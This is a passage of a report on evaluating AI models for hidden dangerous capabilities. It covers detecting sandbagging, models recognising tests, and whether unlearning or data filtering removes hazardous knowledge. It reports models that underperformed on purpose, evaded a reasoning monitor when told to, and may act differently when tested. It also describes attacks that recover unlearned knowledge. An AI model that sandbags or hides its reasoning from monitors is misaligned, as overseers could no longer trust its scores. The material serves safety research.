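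In the Redwood Research post, Clymer suggests comparing scores across successive models. If performance on a dangerous task rises steadily with model size and then stalls while other skills keep improving, the newest model may be sandbagging. Clymer expects models to find it hard to fake a smooth trend, especially at first. But many capabilities improve unpredictably, so a break in the trend often has a cause other than sandbagging. The method also requires a series of earlier models whose scores testers trust.

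Testers can also check whether a model fails easy questions while answering hard ones, which is suspicious because ordinary models mostly do better on easier questions. Clymer cites van der Weij and colleagues as showing that such patterns can make sandbagging very easy to detect. He adds that if a model underperforms on only a few tasks, the gap is easier to notice, but if it underperforms on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the behavior.

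Cedar and Oak roughly match the two sides of this dilemma, and neither could be reliably detected from its behavior. Cedar underperformed on a broad range of tasks, but its errors followed a natural pattern because it was copying a real model. Oak underperformed on a narrow range of tasks. The blue team noticed that it kept failing to use its tools properly during the hacking exercises, but couldn't treat this as proof because the harmless reference model sometimes did the same. Cedar was still much easier to unlock than Oak, as Clymer would predict, because training on almost any task worked.

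These clues are still worth checking, because doing so takes little effort and could expose a crude sandbagger. But a normal pattern of errors is much weaker evidence that a model performed as well as it could.

### Visible reasoning

A model's written reasoning could provide stronger evidence if it states a plan to underperform. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts designed to heighten a model's awareness of being tested made it underperform more. On programming tasks, however, models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform but still produced correct code. The researchers suggest that tasks with strict, checkable outputs may be more reliable than multiple-choice questions, and that reading the reasoning could catch intentions that never affect the score.

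A more recent experiment, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives less reason for confidence. Researchers told Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A separate model then read only the reasoning and looked for signs of sandbagging on questions that had been answered correctly without the instruction but incorrectly with it.

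Telling Astra that its reasoning was being monitored didn't make its sandbagging harder to spot. But when the researchers also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught Astra on fewer than 11 percent of these questions, compared with nearly 100 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of software tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging. OpenAI's general monitoring system, which also reads the answers, caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on WMDP under any of the instructions. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

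These results show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI didn't report that it sandbags unprompted. But they weaken the hope that a model that does sandbag unprompted would have to reveal its reasoning. AISI found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take people under 4 minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. A model that can solve harder problems without written reasoning may also be able to decide to fail a test without writing that down.

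Clymer argued that helpful-only models could be trusted partly because, in his view, models at the time were barely capable of the deceptive reasoning that sandbagging requires. This view would now be hard to defend for the strongest models. A developer can still argue that its model is not inclined to sandbag, but that is a claim about propensity rather than capability, and it needs different evidence.

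### Awareness of being tested

A model that fails tests strategically has to recognize them, so developers track how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, mentioning it, and acting on it. Testers who read a model's reasoning can count only the mentions.

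The published rates vary widely. The figures below for GPT-6 Astra and for the simulated coding work come from OpenAI's system card. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and an earlier version of GPT-5.5 comes from Forkast, a news site. For the simulated coding work, OpenAI had each model continue more than 54,000 of its employees' real coding conversations.

| Setting | Model | Share that mentioned a test |
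|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 (earlier version) | 43% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% |
| Apollo's tests before the release of Astra | GPT-5.5, very high reasoning setting | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, same setting | 41.1% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, maximum setting | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

The two rates for GPT-5.5 show how much the rate depends on the model version and test conditions. Smaller models may rarely mention tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 outputs from each of six open-weight models answering questions from an existing benchmark. It found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs, and at most 0.2 percent of any model's outputs described strategically adapting to the test.

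Different measures can give conflicting results for the same model. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, reports that Anthropic found more spoken awareness in Opus 4.8 than in its recent predecessors, while an automated auditing tool measured less. Anthropic thinks the tool was wrong.

GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested less often than GPT-5.5 did. It may have recognized tests less often, or it may have recognized them just as often and mentioned it less. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the model's system card warns against taking the drop as reassurance. METR, which observed substantial awareness of the testing environment in the same model, has a related concern about misbehavior in general. If later models show far fewer visible faults, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to evade detection.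 METR thinks that checking this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

Sometimes even a model's written reasoning doesn't make clear what it believes. OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of reinforcement learning, an experimental model reasoned so elaborately about how it might be graded that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested.

Evaluators have already limited their conclusions because models were highly aware of being tested. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about whether the model was well aligned, because it often mentioned being tested and the evaluators had little time. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes a similar judgment by Apollo about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

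Those judgments concern propensity. A model that knows its honesty is being tested can behave honestly until the test is over. Awareness is less damaging to a capability test, because a model that recognizes a set of hacking exercises as a test may still do its best. To underperform on purpose, it would also have to prefer a low score. Testers usually can't hide that a capability test is a test, so they may learn more by checking whether the model has any reason to fail.

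Testers could also compare a model's scores when it mentions being tested with its scores when it doesn't. OpenAI did something similar when it compared misbehavior by two models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated coding work. After it left out every task on which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This is some evidence that the models' stated awareness of testing didn't produce the difference, but OpenAI couldn't exclude tasks on which a model recognized the test without saying so.

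## Does unlearning remove a capability or only suppress it?

A model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject would have none to conceal, however well it recognized a test. Developers can try to remove such knowledge from an existing model through further training, called unlearning. The model fails hazardous questions whether unlearning removes the knowledge or only suppresses it, but someone may be able to restore suppressed knowledge.

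*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the gold standard of unlearning as making a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the hazardous documents. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so most unlearning methods try to approximate the result with a small amount of extra training.

### The WMDP benchmark

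To compare unlearning methods in public, researchers need questions that measure hazardous knowledge without spreading it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions for this purpose in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They cover precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, as well as closely related topics, but leave out the most dangerous facts. OpenAI later told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on this benchmark.

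Experts flagged 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, so Li and colleagues kept them as a private test. The model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge, at least in biology.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine separate facts into a workable plan.

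### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which became a standard point of comparison. As a network processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations in one early layer whenever the text is hazardous, so that the later layers can't process the text properly.

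The researchers start with two copies of the model, one that they will update and one that stays frozen. They pick a layer, such as the seventh in Zephyr-7B, and a random direction **u**, which stays fixed throughout. They then train the first copy to minimize a loss with two terms:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average over tokens t of hazardous text of ‖M_updated(t) − c·**u**‖²

L_retain = average over tokens t of harmless text of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

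Here M(t) is the chosen layer's activation for token t. The forget term is small when hazardous text produces activations close to c·**u**, a large, meaningless vector whose size depends on c. The retain term is small when harmless text produces the same activations as it did before training, and α sets the weight of this term. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

Li and colleagues used biology papers from which they had drawn the questions, and GitHub documents about cyberattacks, as the hazardous text. They used Wikipedia as the harmless text. They had also collected harmless text about biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the two kinds of text were very different, because related text could lead the model to relearn what RMU was meant to remove.

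The table shows the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25 percent. MMLU tests general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

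The overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but scores in neighboring subjects fell much more. Yi-34B's score fell from 57 to 22 percent in virology and from 84 to 46 percent in computer security, so the method also removed or suppressed a good deal of ordinary knowledge.

Li and colleagues tried several ways to recover the hazardous knowledge. Probes trained on the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than chance at picking correct answers. An automated search for a string of text that would make the model answer succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but produced only gibberish on the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. They tested the search on just one question from each subject.

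However, when Li and colleagues applied an earlier version of RMU to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based, and then fine-tuned it on the same hazardous cybersecurity text, its score recovered. They therefore said that RMU does not protect models with published weights. They intended it for models on a company's own servers, where the company can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning by customers. They also acknowledged that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers.

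### Telling relearning from learning

The Mistral experiment shows that unlearning is reversible, but it can't show whether the knowledge survived unlearning. The training text covered the subject of the test, so the model could have learned it again from that text.

As with other fine-tuning, testers can check whether unlearning removed the knowledge by using a comparison model, in this case one that was never taught the material. They give both models the same training and track their scores as it proceeds. If unlearning removed the knowledge, the two scores should rise at about the same rate. If the unlearned model's score rises much faster, something left in its weights must have given it a head start.

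A fast recovery shows that knowledge remained. A slow recovery is weaker evidence that it was removed, because the training text may have been a poor choice or unlearning may have damaged the model enough to make all learning harder.

Producing the never-taught model requires retraining from scratch. Experimenters can avoid this by training the unlearned model on text that doesn't contain the answers. A never-taught model should learn almost none of the missing facts from such text, so N(n) should stay near its starting value. It may rise a little because practice with multiple-choice questions or a better grasp of general biology helps a model guess. A large rise in U(n) is therefore evidence that the answers were still in the weights.

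Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning for safety to have failed if anyone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that shares little or no information with the target knowledge.

### Recovery from text without the answers

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested models that had undergone gradient ascent, a simple unlearning method that reverses ordinary training to make hazardous text less probable. They collected public articles related to 15 WMDP questions, had a GPT model write general background paragraphs from them, and checked that no paragraph directly answered a test question. They then trained the unlearned model on these paragraphs and had it answer 70 WMDP questions with the four options removed. The training raised the average grade, given by another language model on a scale of 1 to 10, from 1.27 to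 6.2.

They repeated the test with unlearning confined to a small set of added weights. The original Zephyr-7B averaged a grade of 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered this to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning raised it back to between 5.08 and 5.2.

These grades measure how relevant an answer is, and the unlearned models often wrote broken text, so part of the improvement may be restored fluency. Two other experiments by Hu and colleagues avoid this problem, because success meant producing one exact name or title. In the first, a model had learned facts about invented authors and then unlearned them. The researchers retrained it on questions about some of an author's books, then asked for the title of another. A model that had never been taught the title could not have guessed it, but this one often produced it. In the second, a model recovered the name "Hermione Granger" after retraining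 on Harry Potter passages that never mentioned her. When the unlearning had been light, both attacks succeeded more than 70 percent of the time. Longer unlearning made recovery harder.

Hu and colleagues built a toy example to find out why this happens. They trained a model to memorize lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". They then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, and retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to write "Mark" again, even though the retraining lists never included it. The pair came back in 100 percent of tests after 17 training steps if it had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23 percent if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once.

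The unlearning had made each name unlikely but left the association between them intact. Once training made "Anthony" likely again, "Mark" became likely too. If dangerous knowledge behaves the same way, the facts a model saw together most often will be the easiest to recover.

The clearest result on RMU comes from Łucki and colleagues, who tested Zephyr-7B on the WMDP biology questions. They compared RMU with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely, and with ordinary safety training to refuse questions on these subjects. To score the model even when it would refuse, they counted the option to which it assigned the highest probability, out of four, as its answer. The original model scored 64.4 percent.

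| Treatment after unlearning or safety training | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Training on 10 samples of harmless text | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Training on 5 samples of hazardous text | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing certain directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding a specially optimized passage before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

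Training on ten samples of harmless text undid about 92 percent of the effect of RMU, and the model answered about 400 more questions correctly. The samples could not have taught it those answers, because they came from the set that unlearning is supposed to preserve, which by definition excludes the hazardous material. With 1,000 harmless samples, all three models recovered fully.

The treatments in the last two rows didn't change the weights, so they couldn't have taught the model anything. Editing the activations brought the RMU model back to its original score, which means the weights still held the answers. The optimized passage is the most relevant to behavioral tests because it is a prompt. Łucki and colleagues needed access to the weights to find it, but anyone who had the passage could use it without that access. The 2,500-step search by RMU's developers had recovered nothing, but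 it used a less specialized method on a different model, Yi-34B.

RMU was also easier to undo with harmless text than refusal training was. This result comes from one small model and only multiple-choice questions. Hu and colleagues likewise easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but could not get it to complete sentences about the subject effectively. Recognizing a correct answer is easier than explaining it, so the knowledge that survives RMU may be less useful to an attacker than a score of 61.6 percent suggests.

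In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on other, independent ones. Knowing one fact doesn't help with another, so a model that had really lost both sets should recover only the facts it was retrained on. Łucki and colleagues report that RMU and two other methods failed this test. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, in which training on subjects such as chemistry brought back a model's forgotten knowledge of business.

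Deeb and Roger's design is a good one for developers to copy because it needs neither a model that was never taught the hazardous material nor a judgment about how closely two texts are related. The developer splits the hazardous questions into two independent groups, retrains the model on one and tests it on the other. Making sure the groups are independent is hard in a field where many facts follow from the same principles.

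### Why a low score after unlearning is weak evidence

In the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, the three treated models initially scored close to chance and within two points of each other. After being fine-tuned on the same ten samples of harmless text, each model scored at least 23 points higher, and their scores were up to nine points apart. Nobody could have told from the initial scores how much knowledge each model retained or how easily it would return.

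An ordinary model that fails the WMDP questions probably also lacks most of the larger body of knowledge they sample. Unlearning weakens this inference because its purpose is to make the model fail such questions. RMU's effect extends to the private set of 122 questions, which nobody used in designing the public benchmark, but this doesn't rule out suppression, which can also be broad. Li and colleagues warn that testing only on WMDP may give a false sense of safety after unlearning.

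Sometimes testers can see from the answers alone that a model falls short of the gold standard, a model that was never taught the subject. A model never taught virology should still be able to write a coherent sentence about it, as a person who has never studied it can. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an unlearned model answered a question about influenza with disjointed fragments. This is a sign that unlearning disrupted how the model processes the subject, not that the model is ignorant of it. But fluent answers would prove little, since a developer could train a model to give fluent wrong ones.

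Suppression may still be enough for some purposes. If the weights stay secret and customers can't fine-tune the model, an attacker has to find a prompt that works, and RMU makes that harder. The capability may then be absent within a small budget, in the sense used earlier. But ten training samples can be enough to undo unlearning, and any customer with fine-tuning access can supply that many.

These experiments date from 2024, and most used models with about 7 billion parameters. Che and colleagues tested eight methods of removing capabilities that same year and also found all of them vulnerable to some degree. Later research has tried to explain why knowledge returns and to design methods that prevent it from returning.

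### The form of the retraining text

The obvious explanation is that text on a related topic restores the model's access to what it had learned. Results from the BLUR benchmark, published in 2025, appeared to confirm this. Unlearned models were retrained on text with high, medium or low relevance to the forgotten material, and they recovered more of that material when the text was more relevant.

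Yoon and colleagues reran these experiments and identified two problems. The sets of text differed in size, so a model trained once through a larger set received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the researchers measured it. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and compared the best score reached at any step, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as text about the books.

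They suspected that what mattered was the form of the sentences. To test this, they used the benchmark of invented authors from which Hu and colleagues had taken their book titles. A model learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors and then unlearned everything about ten of them. The researchers tried to recover the ten authors' full names by retraining the model on one of two sets:

- *Same topic, different form.* These were other questions about the ten authors, such as where a named author was born.
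- *Same form, different topic.* These were questions asking for the full names of other authors, in the same wording as the test questions.

They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another and dividing by the length of the longer sentence. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a score from 0 to 1. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the second set and 0.23 for the first.

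Training on the second set consistently recovered more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set recovered none, however long it lasted, even though that set contained the forgotten names. Retraining on the second set recovered names within a few updates. In the first set, for example, one item named an author and gave their birthplace, and the test then asked for the name of the author born there.

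Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking at which words the unlearning had suppressed. An answer such as "The full name of the author is…" consists of a template and a name. Because the template recurred in many of the answers to be forgotten, unlearning suppressed it much more than the name. Retraining on other authors' names made the template likely again, which brought back the forgotten name too. This resembles the return of "Mark" after "Anthony".

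If the explanation is right, a developer can improve unlearning by varying the wording of the questions. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in many forms before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, the names no longer came back during retraining. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because unlearning took fewer steps. The result is promising, but the retraining text was the kind that the rewriting was designed to defeat.

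Given this finding, relearning tests should also use text that matches the form of the test questions. A tester who retrains a model only on text about the dangerous subject could see little recovery and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone. Similarly, if a company that offers fine-tuning filters only for dangerous topics, it won't catch harmless text in the right form.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how unlearning compares with refusal training. Yoon and colleagues found refusal training far more vulnerable to retraining on text of the same form, while Łucki and colleagues found RMU the most vulnerable of their three methods. Both results may be correct, because the two groups used different attacks and Yoon and colleagues did not include RMU in their main experiments.

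### A method designed to resist relearning

Several newer methods aim to make unlearning last. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) argues that older methods fail because they make much of their change to features that hazardous text shares with harmless text, such as common words and general biology, rather than to features specific to the hazardous material. Fine-tuning changes the same shared features, so it tends to reverse the unlearning.

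Researchers ranked the directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations by how much the activations vary along each one on hazardous text. The 50 highest-ranked directions also carried 36 percent of the variation on harmless text. Within the directions examined, 34 percent of the change that fine-tuning made to the weights in a simulated attack fell in these 50. For older unlearning methods, the share was 33 to 41 percent.

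RepSelect tries to keep out of those directions. It first trains a small temporary set of added weights on the hazardous text, so that the model fully displays the behavior to be removed. It then computes the change to the weights that would make this text less likely and separates that change into directions ordered by strength, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Before applying the change, it multiplies the part along each of the strongest directions by

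λ_min / λ_i

where λ_i is the strength of direction i and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512 directions it adjusts. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest shrinks to a tenth of its size, so most of the remaining change lies in features specific to the hazardous text. With this adjustment, only about 6 percent of the change fell in the 50 highest-ranked directions.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five older methods, including RMU and NPO, on three models and five sets of material. Two sets were the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, one was facts about real people, and two were the undesirable tendencies to give abusive answers about animals and to flatter the user. For a fair comparison, they stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed small amount. They then attacked each model by training it for ten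 passes through harmful examples that didn't overlap with the test, and recorded the highest probability it gave to the harmful answers at any point.

In all 15 combinations, RepSelect reduced this probability at least four times as much as the best older method did, with a median of ten times as much. The table shows two of the models before and after attacks. The "adaptive" attacker knows how RepSelect works and concentrates its training on the directions that RepSelect changed.

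| Model and material | Before attack | Fine-tuning | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hazardous biology | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, hazardous biology | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

RepSelect resisted these attacks well on biology. It also remained effective when the prompt included five worked examples of hazardous questions and answers. Llama then scored 0.001 with RepSelect, compared with 0.294 with RMU and 0.517 with no unlearning.

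It was much less effective against abusive answers. Sondej and colleagues report that the probability of each token fell by about 13 percent, and point out that this compounds, so a 50-token answer keeps about 0.1 percent of its original probability. But that figure is for one exact answer. A malicious user would accept any of a huge number of harmful answers, and the calculation doesn't show that their total probability fell nearly as much.

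The large ratios also depend on the methods used for comparison. Under the strict limit on changes to ordinary text, NPO and RMU barely reduced Llama's knowledge of hazardous biology even before the attack, so ten times their effect may still be small. The researchers also tuned every unlearning method, including their own, against the same fine-tuning attack they later used to rank them. An attacker would instead adjust the attack to the finished model.

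The adaptive attack did worse than plain fine-tuning in every case. Sondej and colleagues conclude that knowing the defense gives an attacker no advantage, but the result may show only that this way of using the knowledge doesn't work, and they invite other researchers to design better attacks. RMU also withstood the probes and searches that its developers tried, but a few months later Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the knowledge by adapting existing attacks to it. RepSelect has passed harder tests than RMU originally did, but its own developers ran them, and the biology attack used only 282 training examples. The results therefore support a claim that the capability is absent for attackers with a modest budget, but not for a well-funded attacker who has the weights.

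### Quantization and distillation

Knowledge can also return without any training. People who run open-weight models often quantize them, which means rounding their weights to save memory. If unlearning moved a weight by less than the rounding step, rounding may cancel the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.4. Zhang and colleagues wrote about this effect in their 2025 paper, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Sondej and colleagues tried quantization as one of their attacks on RepSelect.

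Quantization rounds a model's weights, which adds no information about biology or hacking, so if hazardous knowledge returns afterward, it must have been in the weights already. A developer planning to publish an unlearned model should therefore test quantized versions as well. Otherwise, users could restore the knowledge by accident when they quantize the model to fit it onto a smaller computer.

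These methods all try to alter the weights that hold the knowledge. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, instead discard those weights. They first unlearn a model in the usual way and then use distillation, in which a new network with random initial weights is trained to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The unlearned model may still contain suppressed hazardous knowledge, but the new network has no way to acquire that knowledge if it never affects those outputs.

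Distillation can thus use a model that only behaves as if it were ignorant. But it depends on how complete the suppression is, because any knowledge that shows in the model's outputs can pass to the new network. The damage that unlearning did to neighboring subjects, such as virology, can also pass to it.

Sondej and colleagues describe distillation as effective but say it takes roughly as much compute as the original training. With a similar amount of compute, a developer could remove the hazardous documents from the training data and train a new model from scratch.

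## Is a model that was never taught a capability easier to certify?

A developer that removes hazardous documents before training has evidence that no test of the finished model can provide. When a model fails a test, testers have to work out why. A record of the training data gives them a reason, independent of the model's answers, to expect the failure. If the model never encountered the details of a laboratory procedure, a better prompt can't elicit them.

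In Bayesian terms, the training record changes the prior belief. In the earlier example of a capability that appears only once in 1,000 attempts, 100 failed attempts raised testers' confidence in its absence from 50 percent to only 52 or 53. If a training record justified starting at 95 percent, the same failures would raise that confidence only to 95.5, so nearly all of the confidence would come from the record. Littlewood and Strigini wanted strong prior beliefs to have a scientific basis. A training record could provide one if it is accurate and if leaving out the documents also leaves out the capability.

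### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering training data prevents a model from acquiring hazardous knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. The first was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the main training data, stayed in without further review. The rest went to the second stage, a small classifier model that judged whether the text was really about the hazardous subject. The process added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

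In the stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist flagged, 8 to 9 percent of the total. In the milder version, they used the classifier only in the final phase of training, on 50 billion tokens that included more scientific text, and dropped about 5 percent of the documents in that phase.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the WMDP biology questions, but found that a test-taker could get 46 percent right just by choosing the longest answer. They removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second test, the model never saw the options together. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer and counted the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing would score 25 percent on either test.

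| Test (percent correct) | No filtering | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43 | 35 | 34 |
| Hazardous biology, options scored separately | 36 | 24 | 27 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45 | 43 | 45 |

The filtered models scored at or barely above chance when they couldn't compare the options. Their higher scores with the options shown may come partly from skill at guessing. To check whether filtering had merely left the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests, the researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra practice on almost 99,000 harmless questions. Both improved by only about 2 points, so the gap between them remained.

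O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, including papers from which the WMDP questions came. This attack lasted about 10,000 steps and used about 305 million tokens in total over two passes through the papers. They report that the filtered models resisted it throughout, and that it involved more than ten times as much training as the best earlier defenses had withstood.

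Training on harmless text gave the clearest sign that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. The researchers applied circuit breaking, the method of disrupting activations described earlier, to an unfiltered model, but the protection quickly failed when they trained that model on Wikipedia articles. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores. As in the relearning tests, harmless text could restore only knowledge that a model already had.

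O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not very much. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker who can run it could probably run a longer one. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would require more expertise. They also think a different attack would probably have recovered more. The experiment therefore supports a claim that the capability is absent within a modest attack budget, though that budget is larger than the one most unlearning methods can support.

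### Filtering individual tokens

Dropping whole documents from the training data wastes useful text and still leaves hazardous passages in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

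In one study, only about 23 percent of documents contained no medical tokens. The study's document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Anyone filtering whole documents therefore has to choose between discarding a lot of harmless text and letting scattered medical passages through.

Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to label medical tokens. Its training labels came from features that respond to medical text inside an existing, much larger language model. They tried two ways of filtering. In loss masking, the new model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each of these tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

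Filtering the training data had an effect equivalent to a loss of training compute, much like compute-equivalent gain in reverse. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance.

When asked about medicine, the models trained with token filtering often wrote repetitive or incoherent text, but some of their answers were mostly coherent and completely false. One answer gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Unlearned models can also write broken text, and a developer could train a knowledgeable model to give false answers, so testers would still need the training record to tell ignorance from suppression.

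When the researchers fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to match the unfiltered model as one unlearned with RMU. The model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many as the unlearned model. The unlearned model started out worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones but improved almost immediately.

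When Rathi and Radford began filtering after 40 percent of training instead of at the start, it was about ten times less effective. A useful training record therefore has to cover all of training. A company that builds on someone else's model can't use records of only its own additions to establish that the model was never taught something.

### Adding suppression to filtering

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether a developer can make filtered knowledge even harder to learn later. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data, up to 20 percent of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical part of the removed text, which lowered the probability the model assigned to that text. The same method failed as an unlearning technique, but here they alternated it with ordinary training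 from the start.

They then trained each finished model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it could predict other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
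| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovering the capability took about 20 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with document filtering alone, compared with 3 times at the smallest. General performance changed little. But every model recovered the capability, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the number used in the largest model's original training. When the researchers continued the attack, DETER's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

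DETER also makes the training record harder to interpret. The developer cannot say that the model never processed the hazardous documents, because it trained the model against some of them. Training against them may well make the knowledge harder to recover, but the evidence for that comes from attacks on the finished model, as it does for unlearning. The classifier's mistakes also do more harm, because the developer trains the model against any useful document that the classifier wrongly selects.

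### Why the resistance figures differ so much

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 305 million tokens of hostile training. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model with document filtering caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after 0.1 million tokens. The two figures differ by a factor of about 3,000, but they measure different things.

| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Figure | What it measures |
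|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Hazardous biology | 305 million tokens | Length of an attack that the models withstood, judged by test questions |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 7,000 times | Reduction in effective training compute, judged by prediction of medical text |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens, or 20 times document filtering | Fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model's prediction of medical papers |

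The definition of recovery probably explains much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary, phrasing and layout, even if it learns few facts, but it usually needs a particular fact to answer a test question. Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation. Long after the DETER model had matched the unfiltered model at predicting PubMed papers, it still assigned lower probability to the right answers to medical questions than the document-filtered model did.

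The studies also set different standards for the filtered models to reach. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned from only about 20 billion tokens, so a filtered model had less medical knowledge to learn to match it. As a share of the original training, the gap between the attacks shrinks from a factor of 3,000 to about 100.

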